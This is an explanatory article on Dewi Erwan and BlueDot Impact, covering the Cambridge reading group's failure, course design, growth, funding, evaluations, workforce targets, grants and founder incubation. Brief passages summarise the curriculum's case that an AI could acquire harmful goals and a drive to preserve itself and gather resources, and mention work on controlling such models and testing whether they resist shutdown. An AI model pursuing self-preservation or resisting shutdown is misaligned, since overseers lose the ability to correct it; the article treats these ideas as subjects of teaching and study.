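# Dewi Erwan, BlueDot Impact and the teaching of AI safety

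## How a Cambridge reading group became BlueDot Impact

Dewi Erwan is a co-founder and the chief executive of BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses on the risks of advanced AI. Most of the courses deal with AI safety, the technical and political work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI. AI safety includes AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. BlueDot itself does field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a young field rather than doing the field's research. Erwan argues that newcomers should learn AI safety in small guided groups, and that the field needs far more people than it has. BlueDot began with these groups and has since added grants and a search for founders.

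Erwan came to this work through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. According to the notes to Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), Erwan had been executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge. By late 2022 Erwan was a co-founder of the new BlueDot and biosecurity adviser to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, which ran a fellowship on threats to humanity's survival. A later profile, *Dewi Erwan*, by MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, lists Erwan as chief executive.

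### A reading group that suited nobody

In 2020 the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a discussion group run by Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate of St John's College who later co-founded BlueDot. Members read a technical paper or a blog post and then discussed it. Plenty of people wanted to join, but attendance stayed low, and many newcomers could not follow the conversation and stopped coming. Nobody had made clear whether members needed to know about machine learning, the method of training software on data that underlies modern AI. Regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, which varied from person to person. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts to new arrivals and got little out of the meetings themselves.

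Someone who gave up on the group had few other ways to learn the subject. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher to talk. The posts were in no particular order, and a beginner could not tell which were important and which were poorly thought out. Researchers could not explain the basics to every newcomer individually, and people who feared looking foolish never asked. Erwan compared the situation to a physicist urging everyone to take up quantum physics when no university teaches it.

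In November 2020 Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind and then spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. At DeepMind he had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum, and Erwan took on running the programme. Bernardi recalls that the original plan was an introductory course for people about to join the Cambridge group, while Erwan recalls that Ngo also had people beyond Cambridge in mind.

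Ngo wrote little of the material. The curriculum was an ordered selection of existing papers, posts and lectures, chosen for what Ngo would have found most useful as a beginner. The weekly format came from the introductory programmes that EA groups already ran at universities. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to build an AI safety course out of its own materials and had failed. Looking at the Cambridge course in November 2021, RAISE's organiser attributed the difference to using existing texts more than to money or senior staff, and was baffled that nobody around RAISE had thought of doing so.

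The first trial ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world signed up and formed two cohorts, small groups that take a course together on a fixed timetable. Ngo led one and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, led the other. The trial was meant to prepare the ten to be facilitators, who lead a cohort's discussions and know the subject better than its members.

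Applications for a second round, held online and open to people anywhere, opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received around 260, and thought lockdowns might explain part of the difference. The number of available facilitators partly limited admissions. That summer, 28 facilitators led seven weeks of discussion for 168 participants, most of whom lived outside Britain. Some applicants wanted to study governance, so the organisers compiled a short set of readings to replace their last three weeks.

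In a short profile for job-seekers, BlueDot Impact now writes that a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety in 2021, could not find where to start, and so began reading groups that evolved into courses. This simpler account includes the same complaint about scattered material but gets the order of events wrong. The reading group was already meeting in 2020, and Ngo and Erwan designed the course because the group was not working. The order matters for Erwan's later views because the case for guided cohorts starts from the failure of an unguided one.

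### A separate organisation and a borrowed name

Erwan organised the summer round without a proper team and later listed this first among many mistakes. Much of the work was clerical. The scheduling website showed participants in India only one hour of the day instead of twenty-four, so Erwan collected their free times through another site and typed them in by hand. When people missed a session, somebody had to find them another cohort for the week. For the next round, in early 2022, the organisers recruited helpers and offered facilitators about £800 each. They were also adapting the format to other subjects, beginning with alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products).

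This was a lot for a local EA group with other programmes to run, and in 2022 the course team left to form BlueDot Impact. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact described its founders, who included Erwan and Bernardi, as the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of the AGI safety and alternative protein courses. The one reason it gave for the move was that they wanted to work solely on courses. It also said the team had worked with teaching specialists to make discussions livelier, made course design more formal, built systems to help participants meet one another, and collected opportunities for them to pursue afterwards. Most of these changes addressed complaints from the summer of 2021, when participants had asked for more contact with each other and more help with what to do next.

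At this stage, the founders believed that many capable people already cared about the problems and had the skills to work on them, but wanted support before changing career. They thought a course would give these people company, time to read the literature and a view of the jobs available. The announcement includes no estimate of how many workers the field needs.

Readers of the announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, were mostly pleased, but some objected to the name. Another organisation in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, was already called BlueDot. BlueDot Impact replied that it did not expect the overlap to cause significant trouble and promised to take steps to prevent confusion. The team had discussed the name with the other BlueDot in August and September and decided to go ahead. It had begun looking for a name in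 the summer of 2021, and both the team and the people it surveyed had strongly preferred this one. A reader then asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy with the decision or had objected without success, which BlueDot Impact had not made clear. Another reader, who knew both organisations through biosecurity work, was "a little annoyed".

The objectors had a stronger case than the reply suggested. Hear This Idea was already listing a BlueDot course on catastrophic biological risks as "coming soon" in November 2022, and BlueDot expanded into biosecurity the next year. This took it into a field where a Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases already used the name. Years later, in a summary of its work, BlueDot Impact was still telling readers, with the "NOT" in capitals, that it is not that company. By then it also had to distinguish itself from a note-taking app in San Francisco.

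### Growth, staff and money

The table follows the dated history on BlueDot Impact's *About us* page as of November 2026. The 2025 staff figure comes from an undated post in which BlueDot Impact announced a "startup studio" for recruiting founders. Its contents place it in late 2025.

| Year | People trained | Offices and staff | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | BlueDot founded | |
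| 2023 | 900 | Move to London | |
| 2024 | 3,500 | | $5 million |
| 2025 | Monthly courses begin | San Francisco expansion announced; staff of 5 | $25 million |
| 2026 | Over 10,000 in total | Headquarters move to San Francisco; staff of 20, with 50 planned within a year | $71 million in total |

"Trained" here means that people took a course, and the courses include biosecurity as well as AI. The count starts in 2022, so it leaves out the 168 people of the previous summer. It is unclear whether 900 and 3,500 are yearly intakes or running totals, because the 2026 figure is clearly a running total. If they are intakes, the first three figures add up to 4,800, which is consistent with the "over 5,000" in the notice for *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an event held by Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organisations.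 Running totals would also be consistent with that number. Either way, the total at least doubled in the two years after 2024. Much of the increase is recent, since BlueDot Impact was still giving the figure as over 7,000 in spring 2026.

The staff stayed very small for most of this time. In late 2025, five people could run courses for thousands because facilitators led the discussions. The team then grew to seven and, by November 2026, to twenty. Erwan spent part of 2026 writing down how BlueDot should work. In August, BlueDot Impact published Erwan's piece on its five-word expense policy ("Act in BlueDot's best interest"), followed by one on strategy in September and one on six working principles at the end of October.

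Before 2026, most of BlueDot's money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It is by far the largest funder of AI safety work and is itself funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It began funding BlueDot in June 2022. Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces the funder's grant entries, lists a further grant of £300,000 (about $389,000) in mid-2023 on its page *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*.

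Open Philanthropy first announced a 2024 grant of £3,867,018, then worth about $4,977,548, over two years. A later version of the entry, which Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* reproduces, lists $2,468,511 over the same two years, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. The lower figure is the better guide to what the funder finally committed, although BlueDot's history still lists $5 million under 2024. The note gives no reason for the change, but the grant may have been cut by almost exactly half, six months into its term, because a new and larger grant was going to cover the second year.

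Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the larger grant as $25,649,888 over three years from 2025. That is about $8.5 million a year for an organisation that had five staff late in 2025. The stated purpose of the funding also changed. In 2024 Open Philanthropy was paying for online courses "aimed at helping people increase the impact of their careers". The purpose in the 2025 entry is to build the workforce needed for a safe passage through transformative AI.

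The grants from 2023 to 2025 total $28.5 million, or $31 million at the original value of the 2024 award. Even without the 2022 grant, that is between 84 and 91 per cent of the $34 million that BlueDot Impact reported raising by late 2025. A year later it reported a total of $71 million, which means it had raised about $37 million in roughly twelve months, more than in all its earlier years combined. BlueDot does not name the donors behind the new total, and the known Open Philanthropy grants leave at least $40 million of it unaccounted for, less the value of the 2022 grant. It is therefore unclear whether BlueDot still depends on one funder, as it did in 2025.

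## The case for small-group courses, and the objections to it

Looking back on the summer of 2021, Erwan argued that the field had been urging people to contribute without training them. Erwan's comparison with quantum physics suggested that people learning AI safety lacked two things physics students have: a syllabus that puts the subject in order and classes that keep them working through it.

A good reading list fills only the first gap, and Erwan thought a cohort could fill the second. People do the reading when a group is waiting to discuss it. A facilitator can clear up confusion and supply background that the texts leave out, and members meet others who take the problem seriously. Erwan thought meeting them mattered especially for effective altruists, who deliberately look for problems that few people work on and so often have nobody nearby to discuss them with.

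Research on open online courses supports part of this. In one comparison, a course with a fixed schedule kept 45 per cent of its students, while a self-paced version kept 13 per cent. Most of the gap arose at the start. Another comparison, of programming courses, found higher pass rates where students followed a timetable. Neither result shows whether a facilitator or a discussion group provides any benefit beyond that of the timetable.

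### How the 2021 course worked

Erwan gives the number of applicants as 268 in one place and 258 in another. The organisers accepted 168, just under two thirds on either figure. The application form had open questions, which some people answered at length and others in a single sentence. Erwan thought the organisers had probably turned down good candidates because their answers were short.

The organisers ranked participants and facilitators by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. They then divided the ranking into blocks of fifteen participants and three facilitators of similar standing. Thomas Woodside, a collaborator, wrote a program to find three weekly times in each block that suited three groups of five. Beginners therefore met other beginners, which had not happened in the old reading group.

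Facilitators could attend a one-hour workshop, where they practised handling a difficult discussion, and they had a guide with prompts for each week. Many facilitators were only somewhat more advanced than their groups. The organisers classed 11 of the 28 as having a computer science undergraduate's background in machine learning, and only four as having a doctorate or professional experience in the field. The 15 facilitators who answered a later survey had read, on average, about two thirds of the core texts before the course began.

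Ngo opened the course in mid-July with a lecture on machine learning for those who needed one. For the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours a week and then met their cohort online for an hour and a half. They reported spending 4.8 hours a week in total. Five talks by researchers drew about 30 people each, and two social events drew about ten.

Ngo revised the curriculum again that autumn. The new version began with what AGI might be and when it might arrive, then turned to how such a system could develop harmful goals. Designers might reward the wrong behaviour, because it is hard to specify what they want from a complex task. Even with the right reward, a system might learn to pursue something else. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Later weeks covered possible remedies, such as training systems on human feedback, breaking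 hard tasks into parts that people can check, and studying how neural networks work inside. The last week of reading was on governance.

After the discussions, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project. Many wanted more time, a partner or expert help. One would have liked a 15-minute talk at the start about the project idea, with advice on its scope.

### What the participants reported

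About 120 participants, or 71 per cent, attended at least three quarters of the discussions, and 83 filled in the final survey. Respondents rated their facilitators 8.4 out of ten on average, the discussions 7.8 and the readings 7.5. The written exercises got only 5.7, and many people skipped them because facilitators never brought them up. Cohorts varied a great deal, and Erwan admitted that a few "seemed to whittle away to nothing". Erwan planned to fix this with better matching, more facilitator training, backup facilitators and an easier way to switch groups for a week.

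The result most relevant to Erwan's purpose is that participants put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5 per cent before the course and 68 per cent after it. Both answers came from a form they filled in after the course. Erwan chose this method out of a fair concern that applicants had a reason to exaggerate their interest when applying. But participants had to recall what they had thought months earlier, and those who enjoyed the course may remember having been less committed than they were.

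Only half the participants replied, and those who had lost interest were probably the least likely to reply. If the other 85 did not change their minds, the average rise across the whole group was about five points. There was no comparison group of similar people who had not taken the course. The figures also measure intentions, among people who already thought they were more likely than not to pursue an AI safety career. The facilitators who replied judged that, on average, 1.5 members of each cohort were at least 80 per cent likely to pursue such a career.

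A rise in enthusiasm is also an incomplete measure of success. One participant had considered AI safety for five years and decided during the course that it was the wrong career. This may have saved the person years of effort, but it would have lowered the average enthusiasm. Erwan planned to tell later participants that a career in AI safety would not suit everyone, especially while jobs were scarce, and thought many of them might do more good working on other problems.

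Bernardi later made a stronger claim, that close to 80 per cent of participants completed the course, compared with about 20 per cent for large open online courses. Elsewhere in the same piece, Bernardi gave BlueDot's average as 75 per cent. When a reader asked what counted as completion, Bernardi said it meant attending all eight discussions and that the figure came from memory. BlueDot Impact reported lower figures for its alignment course, which taught technical AI safety. There, 71 per cent of participants attended the eighth session in the March 2024 round and 67 per cent in the June round. These figures are still well above 20 per cent, but the groups differ, because BlueDot's participants had applied and been chosen, while anyone can enrol in a typical open course on a whim.

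### From a three-week substitute to a governance course

In summer 2021, governance had only three weeks of readings and three specialist facilitators. One participant felt some of the governance material repeated intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge.

The organisers had a governance track ready for early 2022, with eight weeks of readings and discussions and a four-week project. The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, argued that no existing introduction could give large numbers of people breadth, depth, accountability and career information. BlueDot ran the course from July to September 2023 and grouped participants by policy experience. By April 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) covered extreme risks from AI, the use of standards and regulation to reduce them, and foreign policy.

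BlueDot then replaced all its courses. The team had concluded from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, that AI was advancing faster than their courses allowed for. After more than 50 interviews with experts, BlueDot planned new courses around several independent layers of defence, so that if one failed, others would remain. The layers ranged from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt to AGI, and BlueDot considered governance necessary to all of them.

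BlueDot Impact's current course, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours. It is for engineers and other technical people interested in policy, professionals in fields such as law, diplomacy or national security, and people considering a move into AI governance. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour discussion led by someone who works in the field. The course covers decisions by governments, companies and international bodies about the most capable AI systems, and leaves out corporate compliance. Most of its examples are American, with some from Britain, the European Union and China.

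The syllabus appears in AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, a local version based on BlueDot's September 2026 update. Participants first learn to judge evidence about what AI systems can do and write a short briefing for a decision-maker. They then map who has power over AI and compare proposals such as international treaties, controls on computing power and private auditing. In the fourth unit, they consider which proposals would still work if AI greatly sped up AI research. In the fifth, they debate either models whose weights anyone can download or a slowdown in development. They finish with a plan for the next 30 days and another for six months.

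Unlike the 2021 substitute, these tasks give participants practice in using what they read. The course has also grown from the 25 hours BlueDot Impact listed in an older summary. BlueDot then recommended taking AGI Strategy, its general introduction, first, but applicants now need no earlier course.

### Shorter courses and larger groups

BlueDot has kept the basic pattern of reading followed by a guided discussion, but has changed almost everything around it.

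| | Summer 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route | One course, with a governance option for the last three weeks | AGI Strategy, then a specialism |
| Pace | Seven weeks | One intensive week, or five to six weeks part-time |
| Typical group | About 5 participants | About 8 participants |
| Preparation for each discussion | About 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours; 4 to 5 for governance |
| Length of each discussion | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
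| Project | Optional, about 10 hours | Separate 30-hour course |

Most people now begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on where AI is heading, what could go wrong and what people might do about it. It is open to newcomers from any profession. Technical people usually take BlueDot's 30-hour *Technical AI Safety* course next. BlueDot strongly recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first but does not require it.

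Ngo's opening lecture, which had become an introductory "week 0", is also gone. BlueDot Impact dropped it in 2024 because people confused it with their icebreaker session. Those who need the basics can now take a two-hour course on their own. The project has become harder to get into because the separate course requires coding experience and BlueDot Impact gives priority to graduates of the technical course.

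Larger groups leave less time for each person to speak. In 2021, five people shared ten and a half hours of discussion, or about two hours each. On AGI Strategy, eight people share ten hours, or an hour and a quarter each. Larger groups let BlueDot teach more people with the same number of facilitators, but they somewhat weaken the discussion, the part of the course that Erwan's argument relies on most.

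The intensive week is a bigger change. In December 2024 BlueDot ran a five-day technical course with 20 places, which it called an experiment, and it now offers AGI Strategy and both specialisms at this pace. It tells applicants that both versions "end in the same place" but gives no results for either. Meeting weekly gives participants time to think, and one in 2021 said the course had shown the value of reading and reflecting on the subject every week. But people have less time to drop out of a short course. When attendance at the eighth session fell in June 2024, BlueDot suspected that this was because it had made the course a week longer.

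### What BlueDot has tested

BlueDot Impact has run one randomised test of whether early advice from staff improves projects, a question participants raised in 2021. On the June 2024 alignment course, it randomly chose 41 project proposals to receive comments from its central team, while another 40 received none. The comments suggested ways to narrow a project or make it more original or useful. All participants still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator.

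The comments made no statistically significant difference. Participants who received them finished 78 per cent of their projects, against 85 per cent for the others. Judges rated 49 per cent of their finished projects as high quality, against 60 per cent of the others'. With 30-odd finished projects in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, BlueDot had good reason to change the comments or stop spending staff time on them, and it deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result.

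One possible reason is that people already got enough feedback from their groups, which would fit Erwan's view of cohorts, but BlueDot had not tested this. Another is that beginners' projects fail for lack of time or skill, and advice about the idea provides neither.

Other changes seem to have worked better. The share of all participants who submitted a project rose from 17 per cent in early 2023 to 36 per cent in March 2024 and 50 per cent in June. BlueDot Impact thought the latest rise might have come from keeping cohorts together for the project, providing templates and asking people to set weekly goals. It made these changes together and without a control group, so nobody can say which of them helped. BlueDot has not published a test of whether people learn more in a cohort than from the same readings alone.

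BlueDot has also tried to fix its unpopular exercises. Bernardi and Jones (2024, *What is writing to learn?*) asked participants to write a conclusion on a set topic, which usually took 30 to 60 minutes. The June 2024 round added short comprehension questions, which participants liked.

### Can serious people teach themselves?

When the course began, some people in AI safety thought it was unnecessary. They had taught themselves from papers and posts, and suspected that anyone likely to contribute would do the same. Bernardi conceded that people willing to work through the original material alone probably did make good researchers, and that graduates of the early course had few places to continue. But even very able people lose time making their own syllabus and may miss the most important texts, and Bernardi thought the field would eventually need more people. A public syllabus also lets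 outsiders criticise it and see what is missing.

Bernardi understated how much help existed before 2020. A reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety research group, had published a reading guide by 2017, as had 80,000 Hours and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. This weakens the claim that nobody had organized the material, but it strengthens the case for cohorts, because the guides had not been enough for the people who drifted away from the Cambridge group. One 2021 participant would probably have read most of the texts eventually, but thought the course had led them to read especially valuable ones months or years sooner.

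RAISE, an earlier project that ran for about two years and tried to write its own course, met more serious doubts. More than 80 people volunteered, but most did not turn up consistently, and the organiser spent nearly all the available time on administration and fundraising. Two funders then declined to support it further. They agreed with its aim but did not think the course was coming together. An insider also told the organiser that AI safety needed better research more than it needed more researchers.

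Ngo's use of existing texts avoided much of the work that had worn down the RAISE team. It also addressed a criticism of that team, that people without research experience would teach what was obvious instead of what was useful. RAISE's failure is therefore weak evidence against courses in general. BlueDot was writing much more of its own material by 2024, once it had staff and a steady supply of students.

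A different objection to RAISE applies equally to BlueDot. One sceptic expected the most valuable work to come from people who ask questions nobody has thought of, and doubted that a course could teach this. BlueDot's own review of June 2024 partly supports this doubt. BlueDot found that participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, but that their ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones improved, for most, only from "poor" to "okay". Hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers lacked such skills. The course seems to be a good way to learn what others have done, but a much weaker way to learn to do original work.

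### Does the course spread excitement about AGI?

Other early critics feared that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this fear reasonable at the time, when few people believed AGI was within reach. But Bernardi replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT appeared, the course could add little to the attention AGI was already getting.

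The second reply is much stronger. Applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they care about safety, and what they say on a form does not determine what they will do later. In the 2021 survey, 42 per cent said they had become more worried about AI and 5 per cent less worried. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can worry about a technology and still want to help build it. Bernardi accepted that the replies had not satisfied everyone and thought making the field easier to enter was worth the risk.

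### What the syllabus leaves out

Some of the 2021 participants found the readings too "philosophical" and wanted more about existing AI systems. A graduate of the first trial complained that the required readings on goals in Ngo's revised curriculum took for granted that AGI would pursue large-scale goals of its own. This person had learned only from an earlier reading that it might not. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and changed one of the readings. Another reader wanted more counter-arguments to the usual case for AI risk.

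In 2021, Erwan wondered whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against AI safety's importance, since the existing one mainly introduced the arguments in favour. BlueDot has since put some of this into its main courses. The fourth unit of its *AGI Strategy* course has a part called "Examining the objections". In the governance course, participants have to make the best case for a view they reject, and the readings include an essay arguing that a pause in AI development would backfire.

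BlueDot still hopes participants will reach a particular conclusion. In 2024, some facilitators complained that the alignment course was not clear enough about catastrophic risks. BlueDot agreed, and said a common failure of its teaching was that participants did not grasp the impact of such risks. This view makes sense for an organisation trying to recruit people to work on the problem, but it means BlueDot may see a participant who weighs the evidence and ends up unconvinced as someone the course failed to reach.

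The technical syllabus has narrowed as well. Ngo's curriculum included agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, which MIRI had developed as a basis for understanding advanced AI. Reynolds writes in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that participants in early 2023 could study it instead of governance. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* gave it its own unit. By October 2024, BlueDot Impact listed it among the areas the course did not cover.

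A reader who wanted to create a separate course on such theory still thought the decision reasonable. If AGI may arrive soon, slow theoretical work is less urgent, and most beginners would get little from a week on it. Bernardi encouraged the idea of a more advanced course. That suggestion works well for the individual student, who can study the theory later.

In 2024, one facilitator objected that the techniques BlueDot taught did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. BlueDot Impact now concentrates on methods that researchers can apply to existing models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, interpreting their inner workings and keeping them under control even if they have harmful goals. Bernardi considers the shared framework that courses give a field to be one of their strengths. But when thousands of people enter the field through the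 same course, they are also likely to overlook whatever it leaves out.

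## The case for a much larger workforce, and the turn to grants and founders

Erwan believes that a shortage of talented people limits AI safety more than anything else does. Erwan discussed this with Ben Lukszys in a podcast that BlueDot Impact published on 20 October 2026, and estimated that "something like two to three thousand people" work full-time on trying to make AI go well. Erwan had also discussed talent gaps in a November 2022 interview with Hear This Idea, but in the EA community as a whole.

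BlueDot has used the word "bottleneck" to mean sometimes that the field has too few people overall, and sometimes that it cannot find people for particular kinds of work. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot's notice for an online event, describes a shortage of programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and others who run things. According to the notice, research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only a few.

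This evidence weakens the broader claim. If dozens of qualified people already compete for each research job, training more researchers will increase the competition unless somebody creates more jobs. It also implies that some researchers would do more good by recruiting and organising, as Erwan's colleague Chris Strahle urged in an October 2026 post called *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*.

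The narrower claim has outside support. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported on proposals for independent bodies to inspect AI companies and their models. The strongest proposals, such as one in Massachusetts, would need more people with the right skills than there are, and training them may take longer than many expect.

### A hundred thousand people by 2030

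When BlueDot Impact announced its startup studio in late 2025, it wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that the number "needs to increase to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent worst-case scenarios". The post has no byline, so the target is BlueDot's and not necessarily Erwan's.

The target means fifty-fold growth. From late 2025, the workforce would have to multiply by about 2.7 every year to reach 100,000 by the start of 2030, or by 2.2 every year to reach it by the end of 2030. Even on the slower path, the field would have had about 4,400 people by late 2026, but in October 2026 Erwan estimated that it had two to three thousand. Unless Erwan was counting more narrowly than the post did, the field is already well behind and would now have to multiply by 2.3 to 2.5 every year until the end of 2030.

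BlueDot's general reasoning is that the workforce is growing far more slowly than AI is advancing, which it has called "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". That is a reason to grow the field quickly, but BlueDot gave no argument for 100,000 in particular, and did not derive the number from a list of jobs, a comparison with another industry or a forecast of AI's abilities.

BlueDot Impact came closest to a justification in its plan for new courses, from earlier in 2025, where it wrote that each of its five layers of defence needs dozens of specialisms. Its examples include treaty negotiators, chip security experts, auditors, crisis responders, economists and philosophers. If each layer had 30 specialisms, 100,000 people would come to about 670 per specialism. That may be too many for some and too few for others, and the plan has no estimates for any of them.

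The list also leaves unclear who counts as part of the workforce. Many cybersecurity specialists and crisis responders already do work that would help society withstand an attack. If the 2,000 are mostly people at AI safety organisations and the 100,000 include everyone in these wider professions, part of the fifty-fold growth could come from counting people who already do this work.

BlueDot had reason to be cautious about any number. In *AI safety strategist work test public details*, a document for job applicants, it admitted that neither it nor the field had a solid plan for making sure transformative AI goes well. Without such a plan, it is hard to say how many people are needed. In *Work with us*, a recruitment page from around the time of the target, BlueDot put the need at "thousands more people". Shortages like the one among auditors make that claim reasonable, but they give no reason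 to prefer 100,000 to, say, 20,000.

### "Training isn't enough"

In the summer of 2025, after receiving $25 million that July, BlueDot Impact wrote in a job advert, "We're betting on training people". A few months later, its *Announcing incubator week v2* said that "training isn't enough". It argued that the field had too few organisations with the ambition, scale and speed to make AI go well, and that moving more people into the existing ones would not fix this.

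BlueDot's own numbers support the change. By late 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, over three times as many as Erwan thought were working in the whole field. Some of them studied biosecurity, but most of the rest cannot be working full-time on AI safety. BlueDot advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Even if all these roles were in AI safety, BlueDot would have to train almost 400,000 people to supply the missing 98,000 by itself.

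This led BlueDot to revise its theory of change, its account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. In 2022 it had relied on courses alone. Under the 2025 course plan, BlueDot's specialists would identify what was holding back progress in their subject, recruit people who could help, train them and place them in jobs. Erwan published the current strategy, *What we're building at BlueDot*, in September 2026. BlueDot says its aim is to make sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have capable owners.

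BlueDot now gives newcomers similar advice. In *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*, published in November 2026, Erwan's colleague Li-Lian Ang tells them to start from a problem they want to solve instead of from the jobs on offer. This makes sense if many of the necessary organisations do not exist yet, because they cannot be advertising jobs. But it is much harder for a beginner than applying for a vacancy, and someone without savings may not be able to do it.

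### Grants for projects and career changes

BlueDot's grants are partly a response to that difficulty. They began with small sums for people already taking its courses. BlueDot reported that its first 77 rapid grants came to just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing power and access to AI models, so that participants could test models or repeat published safety research.

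BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and began to fund events and efforts to find and develop talented people. It said some of its most valuable grants had been of this kind. Its staff sometimes approached people and suggested they apply for money for work they were already doing. A grant may speed up such work, but some of it would have happened anyway.

The limit for a rapid grant is now $20,000, and applicants no longer need any connection with BlueDot. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists these totals for its four schemes, from which the averages follow:

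| Grant | Size | Number awarded | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | About $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | 84 | $5.3 million | About $63,000 |
| Media | $20,000 to $200,000 | 11 | $803,000 | About $73,000 |
| Seed | $20,000 to $200,000 | 19 | $1.5 million | About $79,000 |

Together these come to $11.9 million, slightly less than the $12.6 million that BlueDot reports elsewhere. Seed grants, which pay for the first six to twelve months of a new project or organisation, make up only about an eighth of the money. Although BlueDot talks a lot about founders, it has spent more than three times as much on helping individuals change career as on seed grants.

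Recipients of a career transition grant must work on the transition full-time and cannot keep even a part-time job. The grant can pay for research, a test of an uncertain career path or time to fill a gap in skills. Recipients send BlueDot weekly updates, meet with its staff regularly and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally will not pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers too indirect a route for most people.

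Applicants must show that they have already begun to move into the field. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, they don't have to prove that they couldn't move without a grant, but they must explain what the money would change, such as how soon they could start or how ambitious they could be. This is a sensible way to choose people who will use a grant well. But it also favours those most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the 84 grants have probably added fewer than 84 people to it.

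Grants on this scale also could not produce a workforce of 100,000. At the present average, paying for another 98,000 career changes would cost about $6.2 billion. BlueDot also cannot send money to 23 countries, including India and China, the two most populous in the world. The grants make more sense as an attempt to move a small number of people who will then create work for others. BlueDot first planned the scheme with a similar aim. BlueDot's *The Bridge*, an early notice for the scheme, describes the field's biggest bottleneck as "getting the right people to go all-in", rather than a lack of ideas or funding.

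### Five days to become a founder

In the autumn of 2025, BlueDot brought seven people to its London office for five days in its first attempt to produce founders. According to BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1*, the aim was to find at least one pair of co-founders ready to build something. By Friday the group had written six documents, each describing a problem and a possible solution, on subjects including data centre security and the use of AI in crisis simulations. BlueDot did not yet know whether it had found such a pair.

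BlueDot soon gave £50,000 to Exona, a start-up from the incubator week that helps insurers price the risks of AI systems. Erwan interviews its founders, Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, in *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*, an episode of the podcast BlueDot Stories, which introduces them as two analysts who had left Bank of America. Within about a month of the incubator week, Exona had raised more money and started hiring.

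For the next rounds, BlueDot invited the most entrepreneurial participants from its AGI Strategy course. They spent Monday working out step by step how a threat might develop. On Tuesday and Wednesday they devised ways to stop it and called experts, and on Thursday they prepared a proposal for a new organisation. On Friday they asked BlueDot for funding.

Incubator Week has since moved to San Francisco, and applicants now normally bring a friend or colleague they might start an organisation with. BlueDot reasons that working together is the best way for two people to find out whether they work well together, and that most people have already met their future co-founder. It offers successful pairs up to $200,000 within two weeks. It also pays $2,000 to anyone who refers a person it accepts.

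BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* reports 50 past participants and more than $10 million in funding from other sources. Some participants are building organisations that test whether advanced models seek power or resist shutdown. Others want to track undeclared computing power, which could help governments verify a treaty. The $10 million is a good sign that other funders take these projects seriously, but BlueDot does not break the sum down, so one or two successful start-ups may account for most of it. It is too early to say whether any of the projects has made AI safer.

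People who are not ready to found anything can apply for the Deep Field Fellowship, which BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes as "years of AI safety context in eight weeks". It is for people who have decided to work full-time in AI safety but are new to the field or know only one part of it. BlueDot pays for fellows' flights, housing and food, and the next round runs in San Francisco from 1 February to 26 March 2027.

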